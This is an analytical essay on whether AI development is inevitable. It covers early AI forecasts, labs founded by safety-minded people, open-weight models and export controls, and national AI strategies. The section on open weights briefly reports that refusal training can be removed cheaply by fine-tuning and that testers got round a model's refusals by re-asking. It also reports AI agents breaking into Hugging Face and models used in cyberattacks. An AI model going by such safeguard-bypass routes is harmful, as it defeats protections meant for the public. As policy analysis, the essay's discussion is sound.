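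Early AI research also had credible forecasters. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak 2025) notes that the researchers who introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955 did so partly to raise funds, and that by 1972 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was complaining of daily reports that computers would soon take people's jobs. The disappointment that followed made funding harder to get. After the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report in 1973, the British government cut most of its support for AI research.

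In the 1980s, a prediction, an international race and a great deal of public money were not enough to produce computers that could reason and converse. Japan announced a ten-year project in 1982 to build these "fifth generation" computers. The United States responded with a military programme that cost about $1 billion, and Britain with one of £350 million. None of the three programmes produced the promised machines, and the market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987.

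The difference from Moore's law seems to be how soon the spending paid off. A better, cheaper generation of chips arrived every two or three years, and its sales helped pay for the next. American reactors took many years to build and tended to become more expensive, so each one gave utilities another reason to doubt the forecast. Today's AI resembles chips in this respect, because models improve within months and people buy them. But superintelligence has not yet earned anyone any money, and investment could dry up if progress towards it stalled for several years.

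Rising investment does not prove that a prediction is sound, either. Biggs describes how Charles Ponzi's fraudulent fund of 1920 repeatedly quadrupled its monthly intake with no real business behind it, because he paid early investors with later investors' money. In an experiment on a music website, false beliefs about popularity strongly affected downloads, but quality still mattered. Researchers reversed the popularity rankings, so that users thought the least downloaded songs were the most popular. Downloads of those songs rose, but over time the very best songs began to climb back.

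### Telling a good forecast from one that caused its own success

If superintelligence arrives in 2030, just as somebody predicted, the forecaster may have understood the technology, or the forecast may have persuaded people to pay for it. A forecast can also change the arrival date and still be wrong. For example, if AGI would arrive in 2060 with nobody expecting it, a widely believed forecast of 2040 could attract enough money to bring it forward to 2050, ten years sooner than it would otherwise have arrived but ten years later than predicted.

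To measure the effect, we would need to compare the date AGI actually arrives with the date it would have arrived if people had believed something else. Merton made this kind of comparison using a change in behaviour. White trade unionists had excluded Black workers on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. When some unions admitted them, strikebreaking by Black workers virtually disappeared in those industries, which showed that the exclusion had been causing it.

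Nobody can rerun the history of AI, but some comparisons would help distinguish foresight from self-fulfilling prophecy. If AI capabilities kept to a forecaster's schedule with much less investment than the forecaster had assumed, that would be good evidence of foresight. The case for a self-fulfilling prophecy would be stronger if they kept to it only because investment was far higher than anyone had assumed. Researchers could also look at forecasts made privately and never used to raise money. If these were as accurate as the famous ones, their accuracy could not be due to their own influence, although the private forecasters might have foreseen the effect of the famous predictions.

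The most useful evidence would come from comparing the developers hit hardest by a change in funding with the rest, provided the change was unrelated to technical progress, such as a sharp rise in interest rates. A brief scare like the one in January 2025 isn't enough. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable and apparently cheap model, as investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips. But within months Meta had raised its spending plans again.

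## Did safety advocates speed up AI by assuming it could not be stopped?

People who feared AI also acted on the prediction that it was coming. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who thought advanced AI could be catastrophic but decided to work on it because they wanted careful people to build it first. Some critics who share their fear accuse them of bringing the danger closer.

### DeepMind's single team

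Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis later told Fortune that they wanted it to be the first company to build AGI. According to TIME, Legg had expected human-level AI by about 2028 since long before DeepMind was founded. In a 2011 interview he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" and put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". He also thought any abstract analysis of AGI's safety would be shaky until researchers understood concretely how such a system would work. On that view, somebody has to get part of the way to AGI before anyone can make it safe.

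Hassabis hoped to manage the danger by gathering the best developers in one team, according to LessWrong's *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind. A single team would have had no rivals to race, but the plan required everyone else to leave AGI to DeepMind. Elon Musk tried to buy the company in early 2014, but Google bought it instead. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman later attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, heard its plans and then backed a rival, OpenAI. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, Hassabis responded, "This is war", according to Fortune (2026), although he also says that getting AGI "safely over the line" is much more important than the commercial race.

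### Altman's email and OpenAI's charter

Altman stated this premise in an email to Musk in May 2015, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Tom's Hardware, he wrote that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI.

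Altman moves from a claim about whether AI will arrive to a conclusion about who should own it. He does not discuss timing, although a well-funded rival to Google would probably make AGI arrive sooner. He also does not consider slowing AI down or strengthening oversight of DeepMind, either of which would have been possible even if nobody could stop AI.

Altman did want regulation. But in June 2015 he suggested to Elon Musk that a letter about it be held back until the new laboratory was under way, because he thought more people would then support it. Musk replied, "Agree on all" (Tech Emails, *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*).

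OpenAI opened that December as a nonprofit. Preventing AGI from having a single owner remained a large part of its purpose. In 2017 two of its founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", and objected that his own plans for the company could let him become a dictator. OpenAI (2025) described its founding to California's attorney general in more idealistic terms, saying that its founders had recognised AGI's benefits and risks and had chosen a charity as the best way to make it benefit everybody.

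In its 2018 charter, OpenAI argued that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It also worried about a race that left no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping it. It expected to do this once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

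Keeping up with the leading AI developers took more money than donors would give. In an email quoted by Fortune (2024), Musk argued that only his car company, Tesla, could compete with Google, and that even then OpenAI had little chance of being a counterweight. He left OpenAI in 2018. The next year it set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. When it restructured in 2025, OpenAI valued the nonprofit's stake at more than $100 billion and said the change would let it raise the capital it needed.

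The charter on OpenAI's website still promised in June 2026 that OpenAI would step aside for a safer project, and the campaign group Not For Private Gain lists the promise as having survived the restructuring. Euronews (2026) went too far in reporting that OpenAI would no longer step aside. It based this on the promise's absence from a new set of principles. But OpenAI has never publicly invoked the promise, and OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was value-aligned. The new principles include a vaguer expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve safety problems "before proceeding further" (Altman, 2026, *Our principles*).

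### Anthropic's case for working at the frontier

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. The company's premise was more cautious than Altman's. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) forecasts that rapid progress will probably continue, but says that the whole picture may be wrong and that a slower transition might be preferable. The company still thought it had to plan for the future it expected, so it treated the pace of progress as something to adapt to.

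Anthropic concluded that safety researchers needed the most capable models, because some dangers might appear only in systems close to human level and some safety methods work only on large models. If future models turned out to be very dangerous, researchers would need such models to prove it. Anthropic acknowledged that this research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and said that it generally did not publish work on making models more capable. If the evidence showed that nobody could make advanced AI safe, the company said it would "sound the alarm" and argue for stopping.

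At first Anthropic did hold back. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for research without releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March, explaining that the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed. Anthropic's restraint may have delayed the chatbot boom by about half a year but could not prevent it.

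### Competitors, talent and money

Each of these companies was partly a response to the one before. Musk and Altman did not trust Google with AGI, and Anthropic's founders came to distrust OpenAI's approach. Musk started xAI in 2023. Hagy (2023) observed that Musk and Altman agreed AI could wipe out humanity and were racing to build a safe superintelligence for that reason. A field that might have had one dominant laboratory gained at least three more. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams usually make a race more dangerous.

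People who worried about AI also supplied money and research. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI safety, was an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first funding round, of $124 million. Musk helped to recruit Sutskever from Google (Fortune, 2023). While still at OpenAI, several of Anthropic's future founders worked out the scaling laws, which let developers predict how much models would improve with more spending, and their team led the effort to train GPT-3. Safety researchers also helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. This makes models behave better, but it also made ChatGPT pleasant enough to sell. Anthropic counts it as safety research but notes that the field often debates this.

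Warnings about AI also drew people into building it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s, introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, because he had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing an opponent and probably exaggerating, but he was well placed to know why OpenAI began. Legg had warned in 2011 that more awareness of the risk could be "a double edged sword", because large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

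In *Anthropic*, his published notes on the company's essay, the software designer Andy Matuschak finds its case for safety unpersuasive. He argues that founders, funders and employees would all face enormous incentives to accelerate, and that Anthropic did not explain how it would resist them or why other laboratories would take notice of its safety work.

### The case for the builders

The builders' first defence is that other people would soon have scaled up language models anyway. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. That December, a team at the Chinese company Baidu reported that error falls predictably as models and datasets grow, more than two years before OpenAI's better-known paper on the same pattern. Amodei had worked at the same Baidu laboratory until 2015, so the two discoveries were not fully independent. Within fifteen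 months of GPT-3's publication in May 2020, companies in China, South Korea and Israel had announced models of about the same size.

Those dates show how quickly rivals could copy GPT-3. They are weaker evidence of when anyone would have built such a model without GPT-3 as an example. It was about ten times larger than the biggest comparable model before it, and its success showed rivals that the expense was worthwhile. Google also had a capable chatbot in 2021 but released it to the public only under pressure from ChatGPT's success. From this record alone, I would guess that the safety-minded builders brought the boom forward by several months to a few years.

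The second defence is that careful developers changed how the whole industry behaves. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the "Race to the Top". He says a company shows that a responsible practice is feasible, and competition for staff and customers pushes its rivals to match it. He distinguishes this from building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of some practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

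He has a stake in his anecdote, but there is public evidence that other companies imitated Anthropic. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI released a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind released one in May 2024. Governments were pressing for such policies at the time, so Anthropic's example was not the only cause. Competition has also weakened such commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

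Amodei concedes that a leading company does more to raise other companies' standards but also speeds up the field. He adds in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead, which weakens the case for being at the very front.

A model in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) supports a similar conclusion. Two developers divide their effort between safety and speed. One spends everything on speed, and half of the other's safety work also makes its rival safer. With the numbers Grace chose, the second developer should put everything into safety and accept certain defeat, because making its rival safer is worth more than a chance of winning. She stresses that the result is sensitive to the numbers. Anthropic would answer that a developer far behind cannot do the safety work that matters. Whether that is true is perhaps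 the main factual dispute between the two sides. The evidence is mixed, since Anthropic's own essay reports early successes in understanding the inner workings of small models.

### Why nobody can settle the counterfactual

Amodei's standard is whether Anthropic reduces the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". Suppose a careful company brings dangerous AI forward by *a* years, each of those years of preparation would have cut the chance of disaster by *r*, and the company's good influence cuts it by *b*. The company makes the world safer if

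b > a × r

If it brings advanced AI two years closer, and each of those years would have reduced the risk by one percentage point, its influence has to reduce the risk by more than two points to make up for the lost time. Nobody has measured any of these quantities. The dates of rival models give a rough idea of how many years were lost, but the other two quantities concern a disaster that has not happened.

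It is also hard to know what would have happened without OpenAI. DeepMind might have kept a long lead and used it to be careful, or Google might have built AGI with little outside scrutiny. Sutskever and many of his colleagues were already AI researchers, so OpenAI partly moved existing talent, although competition for them also raised salaries and attracted newcomers. A campaign to restrain AI in 2015 would probably have failed, because few politicians had heard of AGI. But even without a worldwide ban, the founders could have chosen not to add a competitor.

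The evidence for acceleration is somewhat stronger than the evidence for a safer industry, because it consists of models and products with known release dates. Whether acceleration did harm depends on *r*, which some people in the field have argued is negative.

### Would slowing down have stored up a jump?

They argue that chips keep improving and accumulating during a pause, so when it ends, somebody can use all the unused computing power at once. Capabilities would then leap instead of growing in steps that society can study. People in the field call the unused power a "compute overhang". OpenAI relied on the idea in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), where Altman wrote that reaching AGI sooner would probably make the later transition slower and safer.

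If the compute available for the largest training run keeps growing by a factor of h each year during a pause, the first run after a pause of t years could use h^t times as much compute as the last run before it. Frontier training compute has recently grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, the jump would be twofold after a six-month pause, sixteenfold after two years, and about a thousandfold after five years.

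This overstates the danger, because much of the fourfold growth comes from companies spending more, and they would have less reason to do that if they could not train larger models. If spending stayed flat and computing became 1.4 times cheaper each year, a two-year pause would allow only a twofold jump when it ended, and a five-year pause about a fivefold one. More efficient training methods would add to these figures. Governments could also raise the limit gradually after the pause, or restrict the supply of chips, which Grace lists as a way to slow AI. The argument is therefore strongest against a long pause that leaves chip production alone and ends suddenly, and weak against a six-month pause.

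The case for moving early also fits awkwardly with what OpenAI has done since. Altman defends "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" and building data centres around the world. If the reason for moving early was that computing power was still scarce, OpenAI is eroding that advantage by making computing power plentiful.

Grace describes another version, in which developers have a limited ability to slow down and should save it for the end. Safety research may be more useful when dangerous systems are close, so a delay in 2026 might be worth more than one in 2016. She finds this plausible but knows of no decisive analysis. Amodei's position now resembles it. He still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but thinks the industry must slow down at "this most treacherous stretch of the journey". Such a plan works only if companies do slow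 down then, after years of building organisations that depend on growth.

### From building it first to asking for a halt

When Grace published her essay in December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release, many safety advocates still regarded slowing AI as hopeless. She thought they applied a double standard, because they were willing to attempt a perfectly benevolent superintelligence but considered it delusional to try to coordinate people. She pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies, and that coordination need not mean a world government, since stigma, local laws and better information can all change what researchers do. She added that even one extra year would give eight billion people more time to improve the situation.

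Grace also questioned who "we" were. She argued that if only fear of China keeps the United States from restraining AI, then China is in an excellent position to propose mutual restraint. In a later article, *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023), she argued that a country can win a traditional arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn had co-founded, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Musk also signed, and unveiled xAI less than four months later. No leading laboratory announced a pause in response,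 but the letter led newspapers and legislators to discuss one.

Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. He had written in 2022 that people could not simply decide not to build AGI. If DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, he expected Facebook's researchers to destroy the world about a year later. The one exception he allowed was a complete worldwide halt to progress in hardware and software. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares call for something close to that, an international ban backed by strict monitoring of advanced chips. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. Yudkowsky seems to have changed his mind more about whether a halt was worth demanding than about what it would require.

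If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, it doesn't matter whether careful people build superintelligence first. Other advocates want a halt but are less certain of disaster. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Hinton, who had once consoled himself that somebody else would have done his work if he hadn't, was among the first to sign.

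## Do freely downloadable models mean that control is already lost?

Anyone can already download capable AI models and use them without permission, so it is too late to control the models that people already have. A common argument is that this also makes it too late for the prohibition that Hinton and others want. Nvidia's William Dally gave much the same reason when he told senators that the genie was out of the bottle. But the prohibition would apply to systems nobody has built yet, and the argument is much weaker for those because they still require scarce chips, a large budget and a decision to publish.

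### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A model's weights are its trained parameters, so anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run the model. A developer that keeps the files on its own servers can monitor what people ask, block dangerous requests, ban users and withdraw the model. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. People can copy the files, pass them on and run them on private computers that nobody monitors.

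Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. This training changes the weights, so a downloaded model refuses too, but users can undo this with a little more training. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues did so with Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, using a single graphics chip and less than $200. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks from AISI's testers, who got round the refusals simply by asking again a few times.

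In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). If the hackers were running their own copy, DeepSeek had no way to cut them off.

Governments can still prosecute people who commit crimes with a downloaded model, and websites can refuse to host it. The largest models also need expensive hardware, but that barrier is temporary because small models improve quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match frontier performance with a lag of a year or less.

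### LLaMA, R1 and the models of 2026

Model weights can spread publicly even when the developer tries to restrict them. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to approved researchers for non-commercial use. Within about a week, someone posted a link to them on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them, and hobbyists soon had the smallest version running on laptops.

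Open models were still well behind at that point. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that it took more than a year for an open model, Meta's largest Llama 3, to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. The next gap was shorter. OpenAI previewed o1, its first model that reasons through a problem before answering, and four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek published R1, a model of the same kind. Epoch AI found that R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, and DeepSeek's licence let anyone modify R1 and use it commercially. But OpenAI had already demonstrated o3, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described as significantly more powerful than o1.

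By late 2026 the leading open-weight models included Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, all from Chinese companies. People can use them to do real damage. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

### From downloads to loss of control

People who conclude that control is already lost are making an argument with several steps:

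1. Capable models are already public, and nobody can recall them.
2. Users can remove the safeguards.
3. Open models reach the level of the best closed models within months.
4. Any capability that governments restrict will therefore soon be available to everyone.
5. So nobody can control advanced AI.

The first two steps are true. The third describes what has happened so far, and the fourth assumes that it will continue whatever companies and governments do. But downloading V4-Pro does not give anyone its successor. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train V4-Pro. At about 10^22 operations per chip per year, a thousand chips would take about a year to do that. Epoch's more speculative estimate for a closed model, xAI's Grok 4, is about fifty times as much. Few organisations can obtain that many chips, and governments can influence who does. Khawam (2026), in *How Export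 Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

This barrier is lower than it looks, because people can improve a published model with much less computing power than it took to create. DeepSeek built R1 on its earlier V3 model. On Epoch's general capability index, V3 scores 133 and the May 2025 version of R1 scores 142, close to o1. Epoch's estimates of training compute for the two differ by only about 20%. DeepSeek had already published V3's weights, so another skilled team could have attempted the same improvement with perhaps seventy chips for a year. Training also keeps getting more efficient. A published model therefore gives other developers a head start on the next one, although a much larger model still needs a much larger training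 run.

The next model will be freely downloadable only if the company that trains it also decides to publish it. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* says that China's government could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, and infers that officials did not consider V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) found that government support had played a substantial role in the success of China's open models, and warned that this support might not continue.

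The best reply is that a single company is enough to make a dangerous model freely available. Suppose six companies can train such a model, and each has a 90% chance of keeping the weights private. If they decide independently, the chance that all six do so is 0.9^6, or about 53%. Voluntary restraint by separate companies is therefore fragile. A law that bound all six would change the calculation, because their decisions would no longer be independent, but if the companies were in different countries, each country would need a similar law.

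### How far behind are open models?

Step three rests on measurements of the lag between open and closed models. The main estimates differ in what they measure and when:

| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 10 months |
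| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI combined scores on many benchmarks into one index. For every day since 1 January, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test is lenient, because an open model passes if it scores higher in at least 5% of resamples of the benchmark scores. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher actual score, the lag rose to six months.

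Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 shows why the choice of test matters. It came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6, above the 150.0 of GPT-5 from August 2025 but below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025. The margins of error for Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlap widely, so the two might be level.

Epoch suspects that the true gap is larger than its estimate. Closed developers do not always release their best models, and open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimise more for the public ones. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make a four-month gap nearly eight months. But private testers often rent access to open models from outside providers, and if those providers run the models badly, the tests will exaggerate the gap.

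AISI measured only hacking ability. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some easy enough for a technically minded novice and others requiring more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one five months older. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier, while V4-Pro did worse. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it used few networks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

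AISI found a narrower gap than in 2025, but later tests give less reason to think it is closing. In October, Epoch estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. In a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI had earlier found GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models." The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness. A model trained on another model's answers might learn common skills more easily than the hardest ones.

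### Restricting closed models alone

Suppose a government stops its closed developers from training better models for a year, while open developers elsewhere, four months behind, carry on. If the open developers keep up their pace, they catch up after four months. For the remaining eight months, anyone can download a model at least as capable as the best closed one, without its safeguards. If the lag is seven months, that period shrinks to five months. With a four-month lag, the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023 would leave two such months.

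But open developers might slow down if closed models were restricted. Nobody has observed how quickly they advance without a better closed model to imitate, because closed developers have never stopped for long. If open developers progressed at half their usual speed, they would take eight to fourteen months to close a lag of four to seven months. They might even stall for a while if they depend heavily on distillation. The measured lag is therefore only a rough guide to how long they would take to catch up.

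Even a lag of a few months can be useful. AISI calls it a "preparation time", in which people who defend computer systems can use the best closed models before attackers get something similar. In 2026, Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release but gave selected organisations access so they could find and repair weaknesses. The Firefox result suggests that repairs have to reach users quickly, because an open model can use a published fix to work out the attack.

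American policy has moved towards treating closed models more strictly than open ones. In August 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review of new frontier models would exempt open-weight models made by American companies. The exemption would therefore cover models that, unlike closed ones, a company cannot withdraw after release.

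### Should developers publish?

Supporters of openness think restricting publication would be a mistake even if it worked. A customer who downloads a model can run it without sending private data to the developer, adapt it to a particular job and keep using it after the developer stops supporting it. Open models can also be far cheaper to run. In AISI's tests, one run of the 32-step attack cost about $85 with two of the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Independent researchers also need the weights for some kinds of safety research, including some of AISI's own, and the developer of a closed model decides how much of it they can see.

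There is also a political argument for open models. *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, holds that they help prevent a top-down system in which a government could interfere with people's access to information. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe, which campaigns against monopolies, says he thinks many people in the industry are sincere in their views about safety. But he notes that closed developers are spending huge sums while cheaper rivals threaten their advantage. Rules against open models would protect the closed developers, though companies that depend on open models also have an interest in playing down the danger.

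The two sides disagree most directly about whether open models help attackers or defenders more. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, and Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI answers, in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He points out that hospitals can't change their methods in a week the way ransomware gangs can.

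Both could be right about different dangers. Software companies can sometimes repair a fault within days of learning about it. A new disease has no such quick fix, so a model that helped people create one would probably help attackers more than defenders, even if every hospital had a copy.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that critics should measure the marginal risk of a release, meaning how much it adds to what people can already do with existing tools. By that standard, publishing a model slightly weaker than one already available adds little risk. The standard is harder to apply to the first model of its kind, since researchers may not know what people could do with it until it is released.

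Staged release is a compromise between publishing a model immediately and withholding it. In 2019 OpenAI published its GPT-2 language model in four successively larger versions over nine months, so that it could look for misuse between releases. Because a developer cannot take back published weights, it has reason to wait when it expects to learn something about the danger in the meantime. But waiting also leaves users without the model and keeps it under the developer's sole control for longer.

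Developers can also weaken a model before publishing it. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing material on cyberattacks from the training data was a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but not a perfect one. Users may be able to restore some of the missing knowledge by retraining the published model.

### Companies that changed course

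Meta has changed its approach to publishing its models more than once. It restricted LLaMA to researchers in February 2023 but let anyone download Llama 2 that July. In July 2024 Zuckerberg wrote in "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward" that selling access to models was not Meta's business. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. In April 2026 Meta launched its new flagship model, Muse Spark, which Epoch AI lists as available only through Meta's own service. OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. It withheld the weights of GPT-3 and its successors, then published those of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. If publication were the inevitable result of competition or technology, companies would not keep reversing their decisions about it.

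Chinese companies became more cautious in late 2026. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of new models. In August Z.ai had carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing GLM-5.3. China's Ministry of Commerce then proposed banning the export of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, and its draft could also restrict foreign use of models it deems "world-leading". These steps would not affect copies already in circulation, but they could lengthen the lag for future models.

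DeepSeek's change is the most striking. Its own account of its training methods had described the company as committed to open-sourcing its models, with all their weights under the permissive MIT licence. In December 2025 Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised the company for apparently not testing its new V3.2 model for safety before releasing it. A year later DeepSeek published a framework that allows it to withhold weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company will assess each model for risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It will test models without its online service's safeguards, because people who download them won't have those safeguards.

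The framework has three levels, according to Inc. Russia. DeepSeek can publish a model after standard checks if it is weaker than the best open model in each area of risk. If the model equals or beats the best open model but trails the best closed ones, DeepSeek must analyze it further and get approval from an internal ethics committee, and it may release the model in stages. If the model matches the best closed models in any dangerous area, DeepSeek must show that it falls safely short of the company's red lines. Otherwise DeepSeek can delay the release, limit the model's abilities or substitute another version. It may still offer the model through its website, where it can monitor users.

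DeepSeek has not yet announced that it will withhold any particular model, and it judges its own compliance. The lowest level also has a weakness because it relies on comparing models with what others have published. If Moonshot released a dangerous model, DeepSeek could publish a slightly weaker one after only the standard checks, on the reasoning that people could already download something worse. That may be true of each release on its own, but companies that each add a little to the danger can do a great deal of harm together, like Glover's bandits, who each took a single bean from every plate.

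## How do governments use the claim that AI is inevitable?

Governments write the laws on AI and pay for much of the research and infrastructure. Since 2017 many have also published national AI strategies, which set out what they expect from the technology and how they plan to respond.

### Four strategies, one story

Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, compared 14 documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. They included any document that a government in office between 2016 and 2020 had officially labelled an AI strategy and that contained some policy measures, and added one American document from 2021. The collection therefore includes formal plans, a speech by the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and a summary of a White House summit. They read each document closely, grouped its themes and worked out how the themes fitted together.

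All four governments told much the same story. They first described a historic change that was already under way. China predicted in its 2017 plan that AI would "profoundly change human society", and Macron said in 2018 that the revolution "is happening today". The governments then turned to international competition. The German government warned that "the fast beat the slow", and the US Defense Department wrote that failing to adopt AI would weaken alliances and cut Americans off from markets. Finally, the governments admitted that nobody knows how AI will turn out, and their leaders offered to steer it.

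Bareis and Katzenbach find it somewhat inconsistent for governments to present technology as an unstoppable force and then say that leaders can steer it. But the two claims are consistent if a government believes that AI is certain to arrive and that its form is still open. Some of their evidence that governments present technology as unstoppable is also weaker than they suggest. In the passage they quote, Macron goes on to say "we have to choose". Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, said that Americans could "take hold of the future and make it our own". Both men were urging people to act. Still, the governments never consider doing without AI in the study's passages, which supports the broader finding that they took its adoption for granted.

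Germany, France, the United States and China wanted to adopt AI for very different purposes. Germany planned to use it in manufacturing, under the label "AI made in Germany", and tied it to constitutional values such as self-determination. France concentrated on health, transport and the environment, and Macron warned against technology becoming a form of authoritarian control. The first Trump administration wanted to remove barriers to business and help American workers. China's government hoped to improve living standards, but also to monitor the public mood and maintain "social stability". These were only plans, but they suggest that governments saw several possible forms for the same technology.

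Bareis and Katzenbach argue that the strategies have a "performative lock-in" effect, meaning that a government's vision can become hard to reverse once it acts on it. The government announces a future, then funds research, supports companies and writes rules to bring it about. The new projects and organisations depend on that support, and critics find it harder to be heard. Leaders also find it hard to change course because they have staked their reputations on success. This process fits van Lente's account of promises becoming requirements, with the state making the promise.

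They acknowledge that resistance or a change of government can interrupt the process. They also studied documents and did not trace spending, so they did not test their prediction of lock-in. Later events partly support it. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025, so that policy was easy to reverse. But the goal of American leadership in AI has survived both changes of president since 2019.

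### What senators did with the claim

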